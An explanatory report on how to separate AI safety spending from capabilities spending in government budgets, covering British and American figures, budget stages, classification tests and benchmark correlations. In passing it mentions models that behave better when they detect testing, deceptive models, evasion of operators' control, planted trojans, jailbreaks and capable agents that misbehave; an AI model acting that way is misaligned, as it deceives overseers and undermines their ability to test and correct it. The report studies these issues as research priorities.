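# Public spending on AI: telling safety from capabilities in government budgets

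## What governments buy when they fund AI

Governments spend public money on studying, building, testing, regulating and using artificial intelligence (AI) systems. This spending covers supercomputers, grants to university laboratories, shares in young companies and software for hospitals, and governments tend to announce it all as one sum. In June 2025 the British government set aside £2 billion for AI. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this included £240 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI, founded as the AI Safety Institute), which studies and tests advanced AI systems; up to £500 million for a unit that invests in British AI companies; £48 million for doctoral students; and a twentyfold expansion of public computing power. Of these items, only the institute has safety as its main purpose.

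Eight kinds of spending are common in AI budgets, and Britain has recent examples of nearly all of them. Research grants pay scientists. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Computing power is the second large item, since few universities can afford the machines that modern AI needs. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes a national facility that researchers and start-ups use free of charge. Testing institutes examine AI systems for dangers, and AISI received a further £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Regulators write and enforce rules, but the closest item to a regulator's budget in that October package is a small one for preliminary work on a "sandbox",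 in which firms try out a new product while a regulator watches. Training is a larger item, with £187 million for a digital skills programme, according to IT Brief UK.

Governments also fund companies. They can buy equity, as Britain does through its £500 million Sovereign AI fund, whose first equity investment was in the infrastructure company Callosum, according to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*. They can also pay subsidies, such as the £25 million challenge fund for AI and cyber security firms in the October package. More unusually, Britain has made a £100 million promise to be the first customer for AI hardware from British start-ups, according to techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of national renewal*.

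Finally, governments buy AI for their own use. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* is one example, though the money also counts as support for start-ups. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the 2026 Budget gave the Army £400 million for drones, which is AI spending only to the extent that the drones use AI.

### Neighbouring terms

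Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Capabilities research is meant to make them able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) makes much the same distinction, limiting its subject to work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". For example, if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, designing a test that still works on it is safety research, while finding a training method that lets it finish longer programming jobs is capabilities research.

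Much AI research is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more useful. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, conclude from cases like this that no clear boundary separates the two kinds of research. Spending that plausibly advances both, including spending on shared computing power, is dual-purpose, and there are several competing tests for classifying a given project.

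Deployment, or adoption, means putting existing AI to use. For example, hospitals in Britain's National Health Service use AI to help clinicians analyse over 210,000 chest X-rays a month. Inventing a better method of reading the images would be capabilities research. Official statistics often merge the two. In *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, a study from the OECD (the rich countries' economic research organisation), a research project counts as "AI-related" if it helps to create AI tools or uses existing ones to discover something in another field, such as medicine. About half of the study's 13 funding streams mostly paid for applications of AI.

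The word "security" causes more confusion because it can refer to either security of AI, which means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and attack, or AI for security, which means using AI to defend something else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two in its draft guidelines of December 2025, and adds another heading for resilience against attackers who use AI. Stopping a thief from copying a company's model is security of AI, while the £70 million centre in Britain's October package is AI for security, because its staff will use AI tools to look for weak points in critical infrastructure.

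Journalists do not always make the distinction. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* grouped the money for AISI, a new biosecurity laboratory and the search for cyber weaknesses under AI safety. The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, so its direct target is disease. Some of this spending could still reasonably count as AI safety, because Casper and Mindermann treat society's resilience to AI misuse as a branch of safety research and list defensive cyber tools and the screening of DNA orders among its priorities. Whether the laboratory counts depends on how much of its work addresses dangers that AI creates or worsens.

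*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes AI safety from AI security by intent, using an example from telecommunications. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, reveals whether noise on the line has garbled the message. It doesn't protect against a forger, who can compute a new checksum, so detecting forgery requires cryptography. Similarly, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because its training data were poor has failed at safety, while one that writes malicious code because an attacker slipped it hidden instructions has failed at security. The paper's definition of safety covers only unintended harm. The definition of safety research given above also includes misuse, so a study of how to stop models from helping weapon-makers counts as safety research even though the harm would be deliberate.

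Trustworthy AI is a still wider official category, which usually adds fairness, privacy and explainability to safety. Comparing two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* gives a sense of the difference. The first covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) left these out and covered only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A study of whether a model can evade its operators' control is research on both safety and trustworthy AI, while a study of whether a recruitment program treats women unfairly belongs only to the wider category. Readers can't rely on the label alone to tell the two apart, since Casper and Mindermann write "trustworthy" where they mostly mean safety.

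### From request to payment

An announcement of AI money can refer to any of several stages in the budget process. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), a chapter of the US budget documents, explains the American sequence. The president sends Congress a request. An authorization is a law that lets an agency run a programme, and sometimes caps what Congress may give it. For most programmes, the agency has no money until Congress passes an appropriation, a further law that allows the agency to commit funds. The president's budget office then releases the funds, usually in portions. When the agency signs a grant or contract, it takes on an obligation, and when it pays, it records an outlay.

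Suppose an agency asks for $50 million for grants on AI testing. A law authorizes up to $80 million, Congress appropriates $30 million, and by the end of the first year the agency has signed grants worth $24 million and paid out $6 million. A reporter could cite an official document for any of these five figures as what the government "is spending".

The gap between authorizing money and spending it is large in practice. For fiscal year 2027, the White House has requested $8,346 billion of new spending authority government-wide. It expects agencies to pay out 78 percent of that within the year and the remaining 22 percent, $1,820 billion, later. Of what agencies pay out in 2027, 19 percent will come from authority that Congress granted in earlier years. Research money is probably spent more slowly than average, because Congress lets agencies commit some of it over several years, while the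 average includes pensions and interest on the debt, which are mostly paid in the year the authority arises. Congress can also take back money it has already granted, as it did with $9.4 billion in 2025.

Britain's figures need a different correction because its governments plan several years at a time. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed budgets for day-to-day spending until 2028-29 and for investment until 2029-30. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion for AI covers the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, an average of £500 million a year. AISI's £240 million, if spread evenly over those years, comes to £60 million a year. Comparing a four-year British total with a one-year American appropriation makes Britain's annual spending look four times as large as it is. Figures within a single document can also cover different periods. The October package has £10 million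 a year for work on how AI will change jobs, and £23 million over three years, or under £8 million a year, for an institute that studies AI's economic effects.

### The case for public safety research

Nobody can tell from a government's total AI spending whether it funds safety at all. Some researchers have proposed that a third of AI research budgets should go to safety, but nobody can check a budget against that proposal, or argue about it, until the budget is broken down into safety and capabilities. Casper and Mindermann, writing with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, hold that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety work. The split also matters because the reasons for spending public money on safety differ from those for spending it on capabilities.

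The economic reason for funding safety is a market failure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, bases this argument on two features of research. The first is spillover. A safety finding is mostly an idea or an algorithm, so once it is out, rivals can use it without having paid for it. The second is that research has a fixed cost, which firms must pay before they have a product to earn it back. In a crowded market, each firm has fewer sales over which to spread that cost.

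In a hypothetical case, five companies could each gain $3 million from a safety method that costs $10 million to discover. Together they would gain $15 million, so the research is worth doing. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $7 million, so each would rather wait for another to pay. In general, a firm pays for research only when its own benefit exceeds the cost, while society gains whenever the total benefit does. For AI, that total includes benefits to people who never bought the product but could be hurt by an accident. A public grant pays for research that is worth its cost to society but not to any single firm.

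Trout acknowledges that the argument is weaker for some safety research. Where customers can see how safe a product is, firms compete on safety and may even overinvest in it. Companies also have a strong incentive to keep refining human feedback techniques, which improve their products. The argument is strongest for exploratory work on rare, severe accidents that harm people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Trout's preferred remedy is compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, which would give insurers a reason to pay for shared research. But Trout doubts that insurers would fund speculative new ways of building AI and calls public grants essential.

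Some evidence fits the theory. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about human feedback. Two were about building systems that are safe by design, one was about creating small examples of misbehaving models to study, and none was about the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected those last three subjects to advance slowly without outside money, because they saw little commercial reason for companies to pursue them. The count is old for this field and excludes unpublished company research, so it is better evidence of a pattern than of today's gaps. Still, two years later Casper and Mindermann listed adversarial tests of several AI agents working together among their research priorities.

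Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. These are opinions, so they can't show how large the shortfall is. The more useful finding for reading budgets is that strong support fell when the question described safety research more broadly. When it gave biased decisions as one example of what the research addresses, the 70 percent held steady but fewer people chose "much more".

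### The case for national capability

British ministers make a different argument for spending on AI, mostly about where the technology comes from. HM Treasury presented the October package partly as a way to reduce dependence on other countries, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the same announcement that Britain could not risk relying entirely on technology from overseas. Earlier in the year, the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices* had promised British firms money and computing power so that they could compete globally. Kendall (2026), the technology secretary, linked technology policy to national security in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech to a defence institute. On this view, a country without its own AI companies, chips and engineers has little say over systems its hospitals and armed forces will depend on.

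Capabilities research also has spillovers. State-trained engineers take their skills to new jobs, and other firms build on published methods. Trout argues that AI research spills over because it is mostly intangible, and says this applies to all AI research. Spillovers alone are therefore not enough to decide where public money should go.

How much companies would do without public money might settle the question. They already have paying customers for more capable AI. The 13 funding streams in the OECD study gave almost $3.6 billion to AI-related projects in 2019. Alphabet alone had spent $20 billion on research of all kinds the year before, and private investment in AI has grown enormously since. If the aim is more capable AI somewhere in the world, a public grant adds little. Defenders of national capability can fairly reply that they want capable AI at home, and that the market may well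 supply it only in California. That justifies some spending on domestic firms and computing power, but such spending does nothing to fill the gap in safety research, since a British company faces the same spillovers as an American one.

Safety findings spread between countries as easily as between firms, so a government that funds them gets only part of the benefit, and its finance ministry may see a reason to let others pay. But Casper and Mindermann see an opportunity, because rivals can share much safety work with little harm to their competitive position, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety.

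### The order of work

The order of steps matters when separating safety from the rest of a budget. An analyst first chooses a test for what counts as safety research and writes it down before looking at the sums, since it is tempting to pick the test that gives a pleasing answer. The analyst then decides whether to leave out dual-purpose items, include them whole, or assign a share. The next step is to establish which budget stage each figure belongs to, how many years it covers, and whether one announced sum already contains another, as Britain's £2 billion contains the £500 million for Sovereign AI. It is worth classifying individual lines or grants only after these steps.

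The result should be a range from the strict count, which is the lowest defensible total for safety, to the broad count, which is the highest. If a £100 million budget has £8 million of what is clearly safety research and £17 million of shared computing and mixed projects, the strict count is 8 percent and the broad count is 25 percent. A single figure between them would mostly reflect the analyst's rule for mixed items. The last step is to check the range by having a second person classify a sample without seeing the first person's answers, and by comparing the announced sums with what the government later paid.

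## Choosing a test that separates safety from capabilities research

The choice of test can change a budget's safety share more than any later calculation. Analysts can classify a project as safety research by its researchers' stated purpose, its subject matter, the people who do the work, its expected effect on safety relative to capability, or the likelihood that industry would leave it undone. The evidence required ranges from a one-paragraph abstract to experiments on trained models, and these five tests often give different results for the same grant.

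### Four tests that need no experiment

Stated purpose is the easiest test to apply, because it requires only the project's own description. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a pure version of it, in which a project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. An analyst can apply this to thousands of abstracts before any results exist. But applicants write these descriptions, and if a funder favours safety, a researcher who wants to train a better model has a reason to call it a safer one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, list grant applications among the places where people pass off capability gains as safety progress. A sincere applicant can also be wrong about what the work will do.

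Sorting research by subject matter relies less on applicants' accounts of their motives. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model discard false matches, which left 6,442 papers. This works at scale, but you can't tell from a keyword what a researcher did with the topic. "Robustness" can describe a chatbot that resists manipulation or a warehouse camera that still counts parcels in poor light.

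A finer version of the test would look at what the researcher has to prove. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do on average, whereas safety research has to show that hazardous behaviour is absent and put a limit on the worst case. If a system succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the safety researcher studies the other 0.1 percent. Navaie offers a scoring rubric for funders and others, but using it as an entry test would exclude much of the existing field. In a pilot of ten papers on alignment (making AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values), only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. The true rate could be well above or below that, because the sample is tiny and Navaie coded the papers alone.

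Who does the research is a poor guide to whether a project is safety work, though it is sometimes the only evidence available, as when a government publishes one total for an institute and no list of projects. Ren and colleagues use the term "safety by association" for the error of treating papers as safety work by default because they come from safety teams or famous safety researchers. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, has confirmed that OpenAI's early work on scaling up language models took place within the safety team he had started there. Counting by team would have classed some of the most consequential capabilities research of the period as safety. It would also miss a statistician in an ordinary university department who finds a way to detect deceptive models.

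Asking whether industry would do the work anyway connects the classification to the economic case for public funding. Delaney and colleagues judged companies' incentives by reputation, regulation and usefulness to the product. Interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal calculations into terms people can understand, accounted for 19 of their 80 company papers. It helps companies recruit, and understanding models better could make it easier to build useful ones. Companies have less incentive to study how to stop AI systems from seeking power, because some of that research would limit what the systems can do for customers.

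But some research that companies neglect is capabilities research. Speech recognition for a language with few speakers, for example, may also depend on public money. Public spending can also be useful in areas where companies are already active. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have reasons to write safety evaluations that their own models will pass, so outside evaluations are worth funding however many the companies produce. The analyst also has to guess at research that companies keep private, and robustness work is especially likely to stay unpublished because it could help attackers. The industry test is therefore more useful for deciding what to fund than for classifying what a government has funded.

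### Whether ethics and fairness count

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, a study of racial bias in a hiring program is safety research, because bias is a harm that AI systems cause. They see no good reason to reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes or future systems, and want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the tests used to score models for safety, adopted a similarly wide definition to decide which tests to include.

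Roytburg and Miller summarise why the two research communities keep apart. Some ethics researchers say that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent from people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller would like the communities to merge, but in their data 83 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp.

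The choice roughly doubles the count. Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Safety alone therefore makes up 2.8 percent of the original 102,329 papers, and safety and ethics together make up 6.3 percent. (Both figures flatter the field, since three of the 12 conferences specialise in these subjects.)

Separate budget lines for safety and trustworthy AI are better under either definition of safety. A government that merged them could report a large safety share while funding only fairness audits and nothing on loss of control, or do the reverse. Under the narrower definition given earlier, most fairness research belongs under trustworthy AI. An analyst who follows Harding and Kirk-Giannini can add that line to the broad count, and readers who prefer the narrower definition can subtract it.

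### Differential progress

The effect test comes from an older idea about technology in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even if people can't stop a technology, they may be able to change how fast it arrives and which technologies arrive before it. *Differential technological development* reproduces his 2019 version of the strategy, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce risks from nature or from other technologies. For example, a vaccine factory is worth more if it opens before cheap tools for making viruses go on sale.

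Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the idea within a single technology. They argued that general intelligence has mixed effects on safety because a more capable model makes fewer blunders but can do more damage if someone directs it maliciously. A higher safety score therefore proves little if the model has also become more capable. In their example, a researcher starting from model A could build model B, which is safer and no more capable, or model C, which is safer and more capable. Model B clearly improves the balance between safety and capability. With model C, nobody can tell whether overall risk has fallen, because the safety work also made the model more generally capable, a side effect they call a capabilities externality.

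They recommend two measurements: how much a method improves its safety metric, and how much it improves standard measures of ability. Some invented numbers show how the measurements combine. Suppose that ordinary progress brings one extra point of safety for each extra point of capability. Model B gains 8 points of safety and none of capability, so its differential progress is 8. Model C also gains 8 points of safety but gains 6 of capability, which would have brought 6 points of safety anyway. Its differential progress is 2. In general,

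differential progress = gain in safety − (usual safety gain per capability point × gain in capability).

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike anything in its training data. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better. But some methods improve detection while barely changing accuracy, so progress like model B's is possible in practice.

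### How Ren and colleagues measured it

*Safetywashing* turned this into a method for checking whole areas of research. Its raw material is benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score many models. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and put all the scores on a common scale.
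2. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that best captures how the models differ. (The technique is principal component analysis.) This single number accounted for 71 percent of the variation, and each model's value on it is its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B had 4.85, and a very small Qwen model had −7.56.
3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always means safer.
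4. Rank the models by capability and by safety, and calculate how closely the rankings agree.

The last step produces the capabilities correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if two rankings of five models differ only in that the second and third models swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

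Ren and colleagues interpreted their results against the average correlation between benchmarks of general ability, which is about 0.68. A safety benchmark that correlates with general ability about that strongly adds little to what a capability test measures. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Area | Benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Ratings of chat answers (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
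| Supervising stronger models | Hard science questions (GPQA), long passages (QuALITY) | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Truthfulness | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Moral knowledge | Recognising everyday ethical considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Moral behaviour | Conduct in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI), not echoing the user's views (Sycophancy) | −0.50, −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous, CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | −0.37, 0.29, 0.33 |
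| Older tests of tricky text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 0.82, 0.66, 0.46 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −0.31, −0.43, −0.28 |
| Lacking weapons knowledge | Biology, chemistry, cyber (WMDP) | −0.88, −0.81, −0.86 |

About half the safety benchmarks tracked general capability. The negative figures mean that models become less safe as they become more capable. More capable models know more about weapons, for instance, so finding a way to remove that knowledge counteracts the trend. Bias was easier to separate from capability than alignment with human preferences was, even though many people leave bias out of safety and consider alignment with human preferences central to it.

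How a property is measured can matter as much as which property is studied. A model is well calibrated if, for example, its answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

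### Later results

These 2024 figures are for models that developers have long since replaced. The nearest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks. It found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same safety label, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was inverse. Benchmarks of refusing harmful requests were an exception. The pattern held for models released both before and after October 2024.

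The bias benchmark BBQ is one example of how a safety benchmark can end up measuring reasoning ability. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ followed their scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks.

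Studies of behaviour mostly find that more capable models are not much safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between their general quality and their safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's lives that covers newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveys 40 benchmarks for agents, which act through software tools, and notes early evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own.

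*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result for anyone who wants to base funding on these numbers. It examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents at work and marks each one safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of 0.85 with a standard knowledge test across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. Switching to a measure that also gave credit for catching unsafe records raised the correlation to 0.71. The broad finding of 2024, that many safety benchmarks partly measure capability, has held up well, but the figure for any one benchmark depends heavily on which models are tested and how they are scored.

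### What a correlation can't show

Even a stable correlation between safety and capability scores describes finished models, not the effects of the research a grant pays for. Suppose the richest developers spend the most both on computing power and on training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Their models will score highest on both capability and refusals, so the correlation will be high even if refusal training does nothing for capability. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that research leaves capabilities unchanged either, because a method that improves a safety score uncorrelated with capability may still make models cheaper to train.

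Finding out what a piece of research causes requires applying its method to a model and comparing the result with the same model untreated, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Evidence of this kind exists for some safety methods. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training specifically for safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvement would predict. This is better evidence for differential progress than any correlation, but it covers only the methods that people have tried.

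Many grants also fund work that has no benchmark to correlate with capabilities. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training) because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Mathematical theory, legal analysis and doctoral training are even further from producing a score. If an analyst counted only work that passed the correlation test, the total would depend on which fields had built benchmarks.

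### A threshold for each grant

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes using the correlation to decide which projects get money. A regulator would help rival AI companies share computing power and data, charge them a fee equal to the danger their cooperation adds (a Pigouvian tax is set to match the harm done to others), and spend the proceeds on alignment research. The regulator would be allowed to fund only projects whose measured capabilities correlation is below a set ceiling. Kapelko describes this as turning Bostrom's principle into a metric that someone can verify for each grant.

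The ceiling has to stay below the model's critical correlation, A/(A + B). Here A is the time for safety research, multiplied by the distance companies still have to go before deployment and by the safety gained per unit of money. B is the safety work still to do, multiplied by the capability leaked per unit of money. If A and B are equal, the critical correlation is 0.5, and if the leakage then doubles, it falls to a third. Above the critical value, research money speeds up the race more than it helps safety, and a larger budget can't fix that. This warning is also useful for public funders, who tend to treat any increase in a safety budget as progress.

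The formula wrongly treats the correlation as the share of the money that leaks into capabilities. A correlation of 0.8 between two rankings of models doesn't mean that 80p of every pound makes models more capable. A funder would also need to know how much safety and how much capability each pound buys, and neither is easy to estimate. Kapelko concedes that interpretability has no agreed criterion and that some projects will always leak into capabilities, but argues that even rough screening would do no worse than today's funding, which nobody screens in this way.

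The larger problem is that when an application arrives, there is no method to test and no model to score. The funder can at most look up how strongly the benchmark the applicant hopes to improve correlates with capabilities, which reflects the area of research more than the project. Applicants would soon learn which benchmarks to name. The correlation can also change with the models tested. R-Judge's would have exceeded a ceiling of 0.40 on nine models but not on twenty.

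A funder can still judge a project's likely effects before making an award, as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) did in 2023. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, told applicants that safety takes more than better accuracy and efficiency. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the call ruled out projects that would improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", a rule reviewers can apply to a written plan. NSF later announced $10.9 million of awards under the programme. A funder could also require measurement afterwards by making the final payment depend on a report of both safety and capability results.

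### Can anyone separate them at all?

Some researchers doubt that safety and capabilities research are distinct, and their best example is training with human feedback. A developer who wants a useful assistant needs a model that does what people mean, and so does a safety researcher. When a rater prefers an answer that is both correct and harmless, that one rating teaches the model both qualities, so no separate part of the researcher's time can be charged to a safety budget. The commercial gain was also large. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* describes an OpenAI model that, with this training, matched the performance of one with about 100 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

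Capabilities research can also improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that a model that understands the world better may cause fewer unintended consequences, and that one that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible mistakes. On this view, a grant's effect on safety depends on what other people later build with the results, which nobody knows when the grant is made.

Even in hindsight, people disagree about how much research on human feedback advanced AI capabilities. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, by a researcher who worked on the technique from 2017 to 2020, defends that work and argues that it contributed little to companies' revenue, because training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. One reader replied that the technique was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra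 $10 billion or so of investment. If well-informed people can disagree by billions of dollars after the event, a grant officer can hardly do better in advance.

These arguments are convincing about human feedback, but they don't show how much of a research budget goes to work like it. An analyst can find out by giving each grant two labels, one for whether it aims to reduce serious harm from AI and one for whether it is likely to make AI more capable. Suppose that in a £50 million programme, £6 million goes to projects with only the safety label, £9 million to projects with both, £31 million to projects with only the capabilities label, and £4 million to projects with neither. The strict count of safety spending, which includes only the first group, is 12 percent of the programme. The broad count, which adds the projects with both labels, is 30 percent. The sceptic is right that the £9 million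 pays for both kinds of research, but if that were true of research in general, projects with both labels would take up most of the programme.

A graded scheme, in which a project counts as, say, 40 percent safety, keeps more detail but makes a guess look like a measurement. Separate labels for safety and capabilities are easier for a second reader to check. They also allow projects in the same field to be classified differently. Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish training a model on people's preferences about tasks from training it on lasting human values such as knowledge and friendship. The first tends to make the model more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Within truthfulness, they also distinguish raising a model's accuracy from making it honest about what it believes. A grant for general chat quality would probably get both labels, while one for honesty might get only the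 safety label.

### Three grants under five tests

Three invented grants, worth £2.25 million in total, show how much the tests' results can differ. All three applications mention preventing harm. In the first, a university computer science department with no safety group looks for signs of deception inside a language model. In the second, a hospital radiology department tries to keep a tumour detector reliable when the scanner changes. In the third, a well-known safety team improves human-feedback training so that a chatbot is more helpful and refuses more dangerous requests.

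| Test | Interpretability (£600,000) | Medical imaging (£900,000) | Human feedback (£750,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Subject matter | Safety | Unclear: robustness is a safety topic, imaging is an application | Safety |
| Who does the work | Not safety | Not safety | Safety |
| Expected effect | Unknown: no agreed benchmark | Probably not differential: similar benchmarks track accuracy | Probably not differential: preference ratings track capability |
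| Would industry do it anyway? | Partly, so unclear | Probably, so not a priority | Yes, so not a priority |

The effect verdict on medical imaging is based on a result from Ren and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.98 between image classifiers' general accuracy and their scores on naturally occurring images that are hard to classify. The hospital could overturn the verdict by showing that its method helps with unfamiliar scanners without changing ordinary accuracy. The industry verdict is based on Delaney and colleagues, who expect regulators in fields such as surgical robotics to demand proof of robustness, which gives companies a reason to pay for it.

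The stated-purpose test counts the whole £2.25 million as safety research. The subject-matter test gives £1.35 million, or the full £2.25 million if imaging counts. The test of who does the work gives £750,000, all for human feedback, the grant with the clearest benefit to capabilities. The effect and industry tests can't confirm any of the spending as safety research, and at most the £600,000 for interpretability would pass them.

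For a large set of grants, a workable rule is to label a project as safety research if that is its stated purpose and the researchers' plans match it, then add a capabilities label if the work is expected to make AI more capable. Under that rule, the interpretability grant goes into the strict count, while the other two go only into the broad count because they would probably also advance capabilities. The strict count is then 27 percent and the broad count is 100 percent. An analyst who expects interpretability to speed up the design of better models would give that grant both labels too, and the strict count would fall to zero.

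## Spending that serves both purposes

An analyst can usually classify a research grant from its description. Budgets tend to list a supercomputer, a testing institute or a cyber defence centre as one large sum with a sentence or two of explanation, and the money may support safety work, capabilities work or neither. To classify such an item, an analyst needs a question that distinguishes between its possible uses, a document likely to contain the answer, and a default classification for when no such document exists.

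| Item | Question | Where to look | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | What share of the hours used went to safety projects? | Usage records, or else lists of allocations | Strict: nothing. Broad: safety's share of the projects the operator names, or the whole cost if it names none |
| Model tests and standards | Does anyone use the results to reduce a danger? | The body's mandate, its publications, and what others did with its results | Broad only |
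| Security of AI | Does the money pay for research on attacks that could cause serious harm? | Project descriptions, contracts | Broad only |
| AI for security | Does AI create or worsen the danger? | The business case or threat assessment | Neither |
| Regulators | Does the money pay for research on serious harm from AI? | The regulator's work plan | Neither |
| Training | What will the trainees work on? | Course outlines, thesis titles | General skills: neither. Doctoral places: capabilities |
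| Public-sector adoption | Does the contract pay for a new model or for the use of an existing one? | The tender and the contract | Neither |

Money that pays for neither safety nor capabilities research goes in a third category, "neither." If a government publishes little about its large budget items, its strict and broad counts will be far apart.

### Dividing a computer by its hours

Ministers and funders change how they describe the same computers over time. Britain's main public AI computers are Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. When the government confirmed the money in late 2023, the technology secretary said Dawn would cement Britain's place as a "world-leader in AI safety", according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. Less than two years later, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a call for researchers to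 use Isambard-AI, gave priority to fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials and defence. The priorities in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* include nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies. Neither list mentions safety, although a safety researcher could have applied under fundamental research. Another call, which Startup Networks reposted, sought projects that "will expand AI capabilities and push current AI boundaries". An analyst who classified the computers by their announced purposes would have to reclassify them whenever the announcements changed, even if their users stayed the same.

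How people use a machine is better evidence. Suppose a government buys a £100 million machine, and users log 40 million GPU hours on it in a year. (A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour.) If 2.4 million of those hours, or 6 percent, go to safety projects, £6 million of the machine counts as safety spending. Someone going by the press release would have counted either £100 million or nothing. Each project still needs the two labels used for grants. If 0.8 million of the safety hours went to work that also makes models more capable, the strict count is £4 million and the broad count is £6 million.

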